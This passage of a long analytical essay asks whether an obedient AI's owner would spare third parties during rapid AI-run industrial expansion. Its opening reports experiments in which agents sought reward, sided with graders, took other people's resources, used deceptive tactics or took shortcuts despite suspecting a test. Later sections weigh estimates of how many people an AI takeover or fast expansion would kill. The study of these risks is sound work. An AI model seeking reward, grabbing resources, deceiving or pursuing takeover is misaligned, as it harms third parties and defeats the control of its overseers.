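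The Decoder reported that, after the July incidents, METR urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious misbehaviour and how training had produced them. An agent that misunderstood its user needs clearer instructions, but one that pursues a high score for its own sake may need different training.

### What training rewards

Developers now train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that measures the pressures making a trait more or less common during training. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

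Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 environments, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. A habit that works everywhere gets 10,000 chances in both cases, so its advantage over the tricks grows with the number of environments.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

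Gathering resources could be another strategy of this kind. If spare money or computing power helps in most training environments, and taking it carries no penalty, training should strengthen the habit of taking it. This extrapolates from the prediction, whose own example is seeking reward. An agent with this habit could still sincerely serve its user, having learned that borrowing other people's computers usually works.

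*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that has to balance a task against a second objective. In this model, selection in a sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing, favours an agent that always puts the task first, whatever objectives its designers gave it. A sandbox usually contains no neighbours who could lose their electricity, so an agent trained there may have had little practice in considering other people's needs.

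Evidence from real training runs is mixed on whether training makes models side with their grader over their users or developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) and did not find the effect. The effect may therefore depend on how a developer trains the model, and better training environments might reduce it.

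### What small tests can say about far more capable systems

A low rate in these experiments is only weak evidence that a much more capable AI would leave other people's resources alone. The tasks were short and the prizes were small. Azarm and colleagues allowed 25 steps per task and suspect that this was too few for instrumental convergence to emerge. In the model with the village and the factory, better machines made digging worthwhile for an agent whose values had not changed. Similarly, an agent that leaves 500 credits alone might take a power station if it could run one.

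Some agents may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and in one of those, a Gemini run, the agent took the shortcut anyway. They could not detect suspicions that an agent did not express.

High rates among present agents are not a simple guide to how a more advanced AI would behave either. A better model may understand its user's unstated limits better, and newer models have not steadily become more ruthless. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier versions, but that the tactics returned in Fable 5, so it is risky to extrapolate a trend in either direction. The office experiments provide better evidence about what causes the behaviour. Agents took other people's resources more often when doing so was useful, and most often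 when nothing else would work. On small tasks, a more capable AI would probably face fewer situations where nothing else works, but an order to grow without limit would keep creating them.

The office tests also miss the most common way an obedient AI might hurt people. Their designers mostly looked for agents that broke a rule or took more than a task required. An AI that buys up a region's electricity at the market price because its owner's data centres need it does neither, so it would get a perfect score.

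## What it would cost to leave other people unharmed

An AI that buys up a region's electricity harms people only because they need it too. If the owner's industry could use something else with little loss, even an owner who cared only slightly about strangers might tell the AI to do so. The region model doesn't estimate how much of the Earth an industry would need, or how much more slowly it would grow if it left people enough to live on. Several writers have roughly estimated that a principal who let everyone else die would gain almost nothing in the very long run. The gain over a few years could be substantial.

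### How industry could kill people by accident

Industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run mines, factories, power plants and data centres, could unintentionally kill people in several ways, including by taking land. A few mines and solar farms would displace the people who lived there, but an industry that covered much of the world's farmland would leave people short of food wherever they moved.

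Pollution can reach people even when nobody wants their land. So far it has affected the climate far more than waste heat from industry. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the warming effect of greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 0.04 for waste heat. But an owner can reduce pollution by paying for filters and cleaner fuels, whereas nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat.

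Industry could also burn living things as fuel. In the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning all the living things on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight delivers there, though he warns that he had not checked the figure for years. If he is right, burning the world's forests, crops and people would give an industry that could collect sunlight a one-time gain of about ten days' solar energy.

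Much later, an industry might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). The Earth would freeze unless the builders left a gap to let sunlight reach it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) gives the Sun's output as 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth's share as 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Leaving the gap would reduce the builders' power by about one part in two billion.

### Ten years of doubling

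Waste heat is the easiest of these harms to calculate. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts. Balbi and Lingam's figure for 2022 comes to slightly over 20 terawatts. Twenty terawatts spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres is about 0.04 watts per square metre.

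Suppose AI-run industry made energy use double every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, which brings it to about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre. For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. (Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light, which leaves 340, and the planet reflects about 30% of that.)

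A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam use this to estimate how far the surface must warm before it gets rid of the extra heat. With today's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) and waste heat of *Q* watts per square metre, their formula becomes

*warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]*

| Years of doubling | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
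|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.4°C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 1.5°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 3°C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 11°C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 161 | 40°C |

All of this would add to warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6°C of rapid warming could cause the world's biodiversity to collapse, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With around 42°C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water.

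People would start dying well before that. A widely cited limit for human survival without artificial cooling is six hours at a "wet-bulb" temperature (the temperature to which evaporation can cool the air) of 35°C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that in early modelling, it took 5 to 7°C of global warming to pass this limit regularly. Later models suggested that parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia could pass it at 3 to 4°C. The doubling industry would cause that much warming with about its eighth year of growth. People with reliable air conditioning could survive, so some people's lives would depend on the price of electricity.

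The formula gives the temperature at which the planet would settle. The oceans would delay the warming, but might not delay it for long. If none of the heat escaped, 40 watts per square metre would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 3°C in a year. Balbi and Lingam think their formula probably underestimates the final warming because it ignores changes in the atmosphere.

The growth rate is the most doubtful input. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, and at that rate ten doublings would take about 350 years. Yearly doubling would require machines that build more machines with very little human labour. But if an industry stayed on Earth and kept growing, a slower rate would only postpone the problem.

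Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway. Only the light that the ground would have reflected adds heat when dark panels absorb it. With perfect panels, Balbi and Lingam's equations give about 30% as much extra heat, so ten years of doubling would warm the planet by 3 to 4°C instead of 11°C. But even perfect panels would have to cover 12% of the Earth's surface, an area equal to about 40% of its land. Panels that converted a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover nearly half the planet, and would lose much of their advantage because they would darken so much more of it. An owner who chose solar power to avoid overheating people might therefore need the land those people farm.

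A sunshade in space could also cool the planet, but it would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight, which crops need.

Moving industry off the Earth would change much more. Balbi and Lingam discuss generating and using energy in space or on lifeless worlds, where the heat would harm nobody. The industry would have to use the energy there, since power beamed to Earth would still end up as heat on Earth. If industry doubles every year, most of it is always very new. If the owner stopped growth on Earth after seven years, at 1.5°C of warming, and built everything later in space, seven-eighths of the industry would be in space by the tenth year.

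If we consider only heat, premise 4 is weak for roughly the first seven years of doubling and becomes strong over the next three, unless most of the new industry is in space by then. Mines and power plants could take particular people's land and water much sooner. How much the owner would lose by avoiding the worst of the heat depends on how long they would have to wait for factories in space to be able to grow as fast as factories on Earth.

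### What killing everyone would gain

Soares's essay is about an AI that places no value on human beings. He argues that such an AI would not ignore the Earth just because there is much more energy elsewhere, since it can take both. He and Benson-Tilsen gave Tipler much the same answer. Soares adds that extra energy now would speed up the AI's technology and its space probes, which could then reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach.

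Soares also gives a reason besides fuel that a superintelligence might kill people. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He expects killing people to be easier than watching all of them forever or building everything to withstand whatever they create next.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, replied in the comments on Soares's essay that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The main gain would be time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for humans, and he guessed that keeping it livable would slow the AI down by something "more like a month than a year". He considered the energy in living things negligible by comparison, and thought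 industrial by-products a much more plausible cause of human death than a Dyson sphere.

Christiano thought a very powerful AI would also need few resources to deal with the threat of a second superintelligence. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggested that providing several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

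Leaving people unharmed would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. He still thought an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, mainly because of wars between AI systems, AI systems too weak to take over without killing, and AI systems with goals other than gaining the most resources, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

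Soares agreed that an AI might care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build some optimised imitation of people instead of sparing the real ones. He repeated that his essay was only about complete indifference. Christiano's estimates do not refute that narrower argument, since an AI that does not value people at all has no reason to use even a trillionth of its resources to save them.

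Most of this also applies to an AI under human control. The amount of fuel in a forest and the time it takes to build a shelter are the same whoever gives the orders. An indifferent principal would also have Soares's reason to fear the survivors, who might build an AI of their own. Under human control, however, any concern for the survivors would come from the principal, as the next section discusses.

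### Uploads, shelters and an intact Earth

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes three very different things that "keeping people alive" could mean. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

The option that needs the fewest resources is to scan people's brains and run the copies on computers, which is called uploading. Greenblatt estimates that this would take about a trillionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, or possibly less. He counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection.

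Keeping people physically alive would mean giving up more resources. Greenblatt expects it to delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and to reduce long-run resources by well under a billionth. The AI might do this by moving everyone into shelters while it boiled the oceans and destroyed all other life. In the terms used here, this would avoid removal by displacing all of humanity.

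Keeping the Earth intact would take the largest share of resources, though Greenblatt thinks even this would probably be less than a billionth. Only this option would let people keep living roughly where and how they do now.

He then asks how many people would die if AI systems took over. He starts with industrial expansion:

- He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care a little, or expect someone else to pay it, such as aliens it met later.
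- He allows about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices.
- He improves these odds a little because the AI might have a much stronger motive, or might not want a fast expansion at all.

He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all outcomes, he expects it to kill about 30% of people.

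Greenblatt then adds deaths from the takeover itself. If industry has not already killed everyone, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He also gives an 8% chance that an AI that specifically wants to harm people kills many of them, and a 4% chance that it kills everyone. He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about 50% of humanity.

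These percentages are not estimates for an AI that a person controls. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes AI under the control of any human group, and his 85% is largely a guess about what an uncontrolled AI would want and who might reward it. For a controlled AI, the estimate would depend instead on how much the principal cares about other people. Deaths from a takeover would be relevant only if the principal used the AI to seize power. The principal's hatred could also be a motive for harming people, as an uncontrolled AI's strange wishes could be.

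His physical estimates do carry over, and so do his reasons why slight concern might fail. One is impatience, since a month matters much more to someone who wants results soon. Another is an industrial race, in which anyone who slows down alone falls behind. He also notes that people and organisations are generally bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources but differ from whatever else they are doing. A company could sincerely prefer that strangers survive and still never get round to building the shelters. An obedient AI could build them, but only if somebody asked it to or it recognised that the company would want it to.

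The estimate of a month is an informed guess about how quickly future machines could build shelters for eight billion people or move factories into space. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt gives a calculation for it. Christiano thought that someone who expected AI to develop extremely fast should guess hours or days instead. Either project would surely take far longer than a month with present-day rockets and construction firms.

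### Turning a delay into a loss

How much a month matters depends on what the principal wants and when. Consider first a principal who wants as much of the universe as possible and does not mind waiting billions of years for it. Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are steadily moving beyond the reach of anything that leaves the Earth. Ord calculates that light leaving today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

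*3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion*

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range, and a five-year delay would lose about a billionth. The share lost is nearly the same for probes that travel at any speed from 2% of light speed to light speed, although slower probes reach far fewer galaxies in total.

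Now consider a principal who wants the largest possible fortune by a fixed date, in an economy that keeps doubling. If sparing people delays all growth by a time *d*, and the economy doubles in a time *T*, the share of the final fortune lost is

*1 − 2^(−d/T)*

If the economy doubles every year, a month's delay loses about 5.6%. The loss would be about 0.25% with growth of 3% a year, which is close to the world economy's rate in recent decades, and about 21% if the economy doubled every three months. Fast growth increases the loss from delay, and it is also what would make the industry dangerous to people.

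Greenblatt's estimates look very different to the two principals. If the whole cost of each option comes from delay, they work out as follows:

| Way of sparing people | Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent delay | Share of fortune lost by a fixed date, with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | About a trillionth of long-run resources, or less | About 2 days | 0.4% |
| Shelters | Probably less than a month's delay | Up to 1 month | Up to 5.6% |
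| Intact Earth | Probably less than a billionth of long-run resources | Up to 5 years | Up to 97% |

The last row gives an upper limit, and the true loss could be far smaller. But it shows that a principal who wants to be rich within ten years could lose nearly everything from a delay in which a patient principal would lose almost nothing. A phrase such as "less than a billionth" therefore offers little reassurance to the impatient principal's neighbours.

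The second principal would lose less than the formula predicts if sparing people only slowed the parts of the industry that endanger them, instead of stopping all growth for the whole delay. The loss would also be smaller if the economy had stopped doubling before the date arrived because it had reached some limit, such as a shortage of launch sites or easily mined ore. A principal who started a month late would then reach the same limit a month later and could still have almost the same fortune on the final day. A principal with no fixed date would lose very little, since the same fortune would arrive a month later.

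Even a 5.6% loss may look small compared with the growth. After ten years of doubling every year, the principal who waited a month would be about 967 times as rich as at the start, instead of 1,024 times. The loss would matter more to a principal who needed to stay ahead of a rival, because a small delay could determine who controlled the remaining resources.

### When a billionth is still too much

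The month's delay puts one part in 60 billion of the universe out of reach, which is about a third of a galaxy. If a principal values each additional star as much as the last, that loss could easily outweigh a slight concern for people. This is the "rapid swamping" Thorstad described.

A reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes unintentionally illustrates this. The reader imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use as it likes. If it killed 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from 8 million stars. The reader concludes that this AI would accept slower industrial expansion to avoid killing people.

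Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so a month's delay would lose at least 17 billion of them if the probes travelled at close to the speed of light. This AI values those stars over 2,000 times as much as all the people on Earth, so it would wait only about 20 minutes, not a month, to leave those people unharmed. The same calculation would apply to a human principal who valued stars and strangers in this way, such as a utilitarian who wanted to fill every reachable galaxy with happy minds.

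Slight concern protects other people much better if it means being willing to give up a small share of whatever one has. A principal who would give up a billionth of any amount of resources to keep strangers alive would accept the month's delay whether they stood to gain one planet or 20 billion galaxies. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. If each doubling of resources adds equally to the principal's satisfaction, losing one part in 60 billion reduces that satisfaction by about a forty-billionth of what one doubling adds, and a very faint concern for eight billion people could outweigh that. A side constraint against killing would apply regardless of the number of stars.

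The tiny fractions of resources that Christiano and Greenblatt estimate do not by themselves show that a principal who cares only slightly about other people would leave them unharmed. That also depends on how the principal values very large amounts of resources, and the hardest case is a principal who always wants more galaxies.

Even that principal might have other reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or improved what people went on to do in each galaxy by the same proportion. Someone who cared only about the number of stars they reached would therefore want to test the probes very thoroughly before launching. If the AI could build shelters or move its factories off the Earth during those tests, sparing people might not delay the launch.

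## Whether the person in control would pay that cost

Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that a person who controls an obedient superintelligence and has even a little goodwill should be happy to order it to leave everyone else unharmed, if doing so uses up only a billionth of what that person could ever own. The average person gives little to strangers, but Herd thinks few people give exactly nothing. The person in control would also only have to ask, since the superintelligence would do the work.

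If Herd is right, premise 5 fails for mass killing unless the principal is unusually callous. His argument assumes that most people have some goodwill towards strangers and that they would keep it after gaining enormous power. Economists have measured this goodwill many times, but nobody has been able to test whether it would last.

### What people give to strangers

In the dictator game, a standard economics experiment, a player receives some money, often about $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. In a variant called the taking game, the stranger starts with the money and the player decides how much to take. The taking game is closer to the choice facing a principal whose AI could dig up a village.

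*Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments with this variant. On average, players left the stranger 35.5% of the money and took the rest. In the ordinary dictator games that most of the studies ran for comparison, players gave away 27.5%. So people seem to find it somewhat harder to take money than to keep it. The gap was wider when whoever started with the money had earned it, so people may also be more reluctant to take houses that villagers built themselves.

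Leaving a stranger a pound in the taking game is more generous than sparing the village, because the player gives up a pound to save the stranger a pound, while the principal in the earlier example would give up 2 points of welfare to save the villagers 100. Most people who leave something in the game would therefore spare the village, if they behaved the same way when the stakes were enormous. But in an earlier pooled analysis that Flage cites, Engel found that 36% of players in dictator games kept everything. A good average is less reassuring when a single person controls the AI, because that person could be one of those who would keep everything.

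People may also need to notice that they are taking something before they feel reluctant to take it. One explanation Flage considers for this reluctance is that players want to think well of themselves even when nobody is watching. Someone whose AI buys land at the market price may not feel that they have taken anything, so this reluctance probably protects people better against eviction and killing than against being crowded out.

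Outside the laboratory, people give away much smaller shares. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) found, in a survey of more than 60,000 people, that 61% had donated in the past year and that people gave 1% of their income on average, ranging from 1.6% in Africa to 0.6% in Europe. Governments give a smaller share. According to preliminary OECD figures (2026), aid from its main group of donor countries was 0.26% of their combined national income in 2025, down from 0.34% the year before. Only four countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

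The very rich are probably a better guide to the owner of a powerful AI, and they vary widely in how much they give away. Forbes calculated for one of its annual lists that the 400 richest Americans had together given away 4.6% of their wealth, and that 40% of them had given less than 1%. MacKenzie Scott has donated 46% of her net worth, according to Fortune (2026), while Elon Musk has donated 0.06% of his, according to IBTimes UK.

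Even 0.06% is 600,000 times a billionth, so if the estimates in the previous section are right, a patient principal who was only that generous could easily accept the loss from leaving the Earth intact. An impatient principal might not be willing to. In an economy that doubles every year, a month's delay could reduce the principal's fortune at a fixed later date by 5.6%, and three-quarters of the richest Americans have given away a smaller share than that.

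Charity is an imperfect guide, because most people would give up far more to avoid killing someone than to save a stranger. Deaths from industrial heat fall between these cases, because the principal causes them but does not intend them and may never meet anyone affected.

### Whether secure power makes people kinder

Herd wrote his essay as part of a debate with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, about how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few. They exchanged drafts for about a month and still disagreed at the end. Both would prefer not to build such an AI, or to build one that follows human morality instead of orders.

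Herd thinks most people are "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them ill. In his view, competition for power makes such people worse. Past rulers feared rivals and often risked torture or death if they lost power. They also wanted wealth that they could get only from other people, and their advisers lied to please them. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

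A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no such rivals, shortages or lies, so Herd expects secure power to "purify" most people. The ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser and critics who could call him a tyrant but not hurt him. Herd puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99%, and of very bad ones at 1 to 10%. He worries most about a truly horrible person gaining control. He also lists less horrible rulers who want something strange, such as an empty universe to be alone in.

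The evidence for this is thin, as Herd largely admits. Nobody has ever held secure, absolute power, and he says the psychological research supports him only indirectly. His most detailed historical example is the Russian nobility in the last years of serfdom, who he thinks exploited their serfs mainly for money and rarely out of cruelty. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

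One reader of Herd's essay called it wishful thinking, arguing that ordinary evil is hurting others badly for a small profit or pleasure. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, since a superintelligence could produce so much more than everyone else.

The fraction *f* from the region model, the weight a principal gives to a stranger's loss, is useful for judging this dispute. A noble who inflicted 100 points of suffering for 1 point of gain had an *f* below 0.01. Herd can accept that, because his argument requires only that the principal have some concern for others and gain very little from harming them. But if *f* can be that low, his argument depends on the gain being very small, which it might not be during a fast industrial expansion.

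cousin_it expects unlimited power to make rulers worse. He argues that subjects have usually suffered more when power over them was more absolute and less accountable, and that the same king could be good to his own citizens and horrible to his colonial subjects. If people were as good by nature as Herd hopes, he added in the comments, there would be much less easily preventable homelessness today. A ruler with vast territory could certainly spare some of it for his favourite creatures. But he might not choose existing people as his favourites, since he could create new ones. Even a ruler who meant well might impose a religion or ideology on everyone, like the principal in the Bit Universe who wants every cell to be a 1.

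Rulers have always preferred people who agree with them, cousin_it argues, so he doesn't expect the AI to be a wise adviser either. He notes that the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. If an AI agreed with everything a ruler said, other people could come to seem less and less real to that ruler. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember asking. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead them to ask their AI for flattery. This is a large concession, because his hopes for the ruler's moral growth depend heavily on honest advice.

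A commenter on the debate doubted that comfort improves people. The commenter argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, and that a ruler could avoid both. The commenter thought a three-year-old who got whatever they asked for, and faced only the challenges they requested, would probably not grow into the best version of themselves.

The commenter also thought that Herd was relying on time, since a ruler who has a small chance each day of asking for help in becoming a better person will almost certainly ask eventually. But the ruler might first ask for some other change to their own mind that makes them lose interest in improving. If the two requests are equally likely on any given day, the harmful one will come first half the time, however long the ruler lives.

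Improvement may also come too late for third parties. Herd expects it over decades or centuries and allows that the transition could be rough, but an industry that doubled every year could make the Earth dangerously hot in about eight years. People who died in the first decade would gain nothing from the principal's later wisdom, so their safety depends mostly on how decent the principal is at the start.

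### Who ends up in control

How decent the principal is may depend on how they came to control the AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson compares people using AI to seize power over the world with AI seizing power for itself. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse.

Part of Davidson's case applies only to disobedient AI. He thinks current models are kinder and more honest than people, and that training can reward good behaviour far more consistently than evolution or society does. An AI that adopts its principal's aims would not extend that kindness to third parties. His point about selection still applies to an AI under human control. People willing to take over the world are probably less moral than average, and he expects many to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and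 psychopathy). Some may be vengeful or sadistic, which he considers less likely in an AI.

People who place no value on strangers' lives could be rare in the population but common among the people in control, if they are much more likely than others to gain control. Suppose they are one person in 100 and are ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control. They would then make up about 9% of the people in control, because 10 ÷ (10 + 99) is about 0.09. If they were a hundred times as likely, they would make up about half.

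Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for cooperation, property, law and freedom. This puts third parties at greater risk, because their best protection may be that the person in control refuses to kill even when killing would serve their goals, and people who seize power are less likely to have such limits.

Like Herd, Davidson sees some hope in abundance. Bad people often do harm because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Someone could also come to control a powerful AI without seizing power, for example by winning an election or founding a successful company. These routes probably select for ambition, but they select less strongly for contempt for other people's rights than seizing power does.

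Readers replying to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong discussed whether such a ruler would let anyone else live. One reader thought that almost no competent person wants human extinction. This reader argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want love or want everyone to cower in fear.

Another reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed followers, but if he could have replaced anyone with machines, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The reader also expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. If so, a ruler's wish for company may not keep other people alive. A wish to be feared might keep them alive, but it would not make their lives good.

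A further reply suggested that a human dictator would leave most of the universe in fairly good condition and do the most harm in the places he could see for himself. This should not reassure third parties much, because they would live on the same planet as the dictator.

### Harm the principal never hears about

A decent person who controls an AI can still hurt others by not asking how the AI's plans will affect them. One of the risks Herd lists is a basically good ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and neglects to correct it.

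People often leave things as they are, which Flage mentions as a possible reason why players leave more money in the taking game, where taking requires an active choice. If an AI expands its industry unless told otherwise, the person in control must make an active choice to protect people. If they never think about the matter, the expansion goes ahead.

A principal's neglect would mostly harm people through crowding out, because rising prices can hurt them without the principal ever having to make a decision. Displacement is harder to overlook, since somebody has to remove the residents. A faithful AI would avoid plans that plainly killed people, or ask first, but it might miss deaths that its plans caused indirectly, such as those of people on a hotter planet who could no longer afford air conditioning.

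The person in control could prevent much of this harm, while giving up almost nothing, with a standing order that the AI report any plan likely to kill or impoverish people. But they would have to think of giving the order, and a ruler who dislikes bad news might cancel it.

### A principal in a hurry

Impatience can come from kindness as well as greed. About 60 million people die each year, so a principal who believed that AI would soon cure ageing and disease might think that every month of delay meant up to five million avoidable deaths. Bostrom (2003) explains in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to want advanced technology quickly, because those people may otherwise die of old age before they can benefit. Such a principal might knowingly displace a few million people in the hope of saving many more. A selfish principal of 80 would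 have a similar reason to hurry, but would be trying to save only their own life.

An impatient person in control who had a modest amount of goodwill might move everyone into shelters, which Greenblatt expects would delay industry much less than keeping the Earth intact. This might prevent removal, but it would displace nearly everyone.

Crowding out would probably happen well before that, since a principal in a hurry might buy up existing electricity supplies and put off compensating the people who relied on them.

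### People who count for less

Many people feel the most goodwill toward those near them. The Charities Aid Foundation found that 56% of people support charities that work locally, while only 22% support charities that work across many countries. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that states are generally more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more.

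Suppose a president cares a tenth as much about a citizen's loss as about an equal loss of their own, and a hundredth as much about a foreigner's. An AI could again dig up a village, and the villagers would lose 100 points while the president gained 2. If the villagers are citizens, the president counts their loss as 10 points and spares them. If they are foreigners, the president counts it as 1 point and orders the digging. The president has some goodwill towards both villages, but it protects the foreign one only if the president would gain less than 1 point.

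Crowding out and displacement would therefore first harm people outside the group the principal cares about. The principal might compensate citizens, but not foreigners, for higher electricity prices. To choose removal, the principal would usually have to care almost nothing about the victims, since people lose so much when they die.

Concern for foreigners can also fade quickly. The OECD reports that American aid fell by 57% in 2025. A government can later restore an aid budget, but that won't help people who have died in the meantime. Someone who controls a powerful AI would have to keep choosing to leave people unharmed for as long as the AI's industry could use the resources they depend on.

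### A better use for the matter

Goodwill could even count against people's survival if the principal extended it to minds that do not exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They think conscious digital minds could be super-beneficiaries because they might need little energy, think thousands of times faster than humans, copy themselves whenever there was hardware to run on, and feel more intense pleasure with less suffering. In one of their examples, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

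Shulman and Bostrom say that if well-being is all that matters and these minds already exist, the simple utilitarian conclusion is to give them everything and "let humanity perish" once people are no longer useful. They do not endorse this conclusion, but a principal who did could order humanity's removal in the sincere belief that it was benevolent, and an obedient AI would carry out the order.

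Delay is also a serious matter for a principal of this kind. Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost while the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, go unused. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each able to power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and 10¹⁷ operations per second to run a human mind:

*10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time*

If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If we count only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second. Even at this lower rate, a principal who valued all possible lives equally and considered only delay would not wait a thousandth of a second to save the eight billion people now alive.

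Bostrom himself concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, for much the same reason that Ord accepted a delay. He estimated that reducing the risk of never settling the galaxies by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. An attempt to kill everyone could easily provoke a war that reduced the chance of success by far more than saving a month would justify. But this reasoning would not deter a principal who is sure of winning. Such a principal would consider even a one-in-a-trillion chance of survivors wrecking the project more important than their lives, unless guarding against them removed the danger.

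More ordinary moral beliefs can also lead to humans being crowded out. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income. If digital minds are free to reproduce, their numbers could grow until each share was enough to sustain a digital mind but too small to keep a human alive. Humans would then starve under this impartial policy unless the government favoured them or limited copying.

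Some moral views offer more protection. Many people think there is no duty to create happy beings, and a principal who agreed would have no moral reason to replace anyone. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this defence fails once the digital minds exist and have needs of their own. A rule against seizing other people's property would still forbid displacement and removal, but it would not require a government to keep paying people an income.

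Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise, such as giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiary digital minds and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. If keeping the Earth intact takes less than a billionth of long-run resources, 0.01% is more than 100,000 times what is needed.

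A principal with doubts about utilitarianism would have good reason to accept such a compromise. But one reason for it is the need to reach agreement with people who have other values, and a person who already controls everything has no such need. A principal who was certain of the theory would see the 0.01% as an enormous number of happy lives that somebody chose not to create.

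## Rivalry between people who control advanced AI

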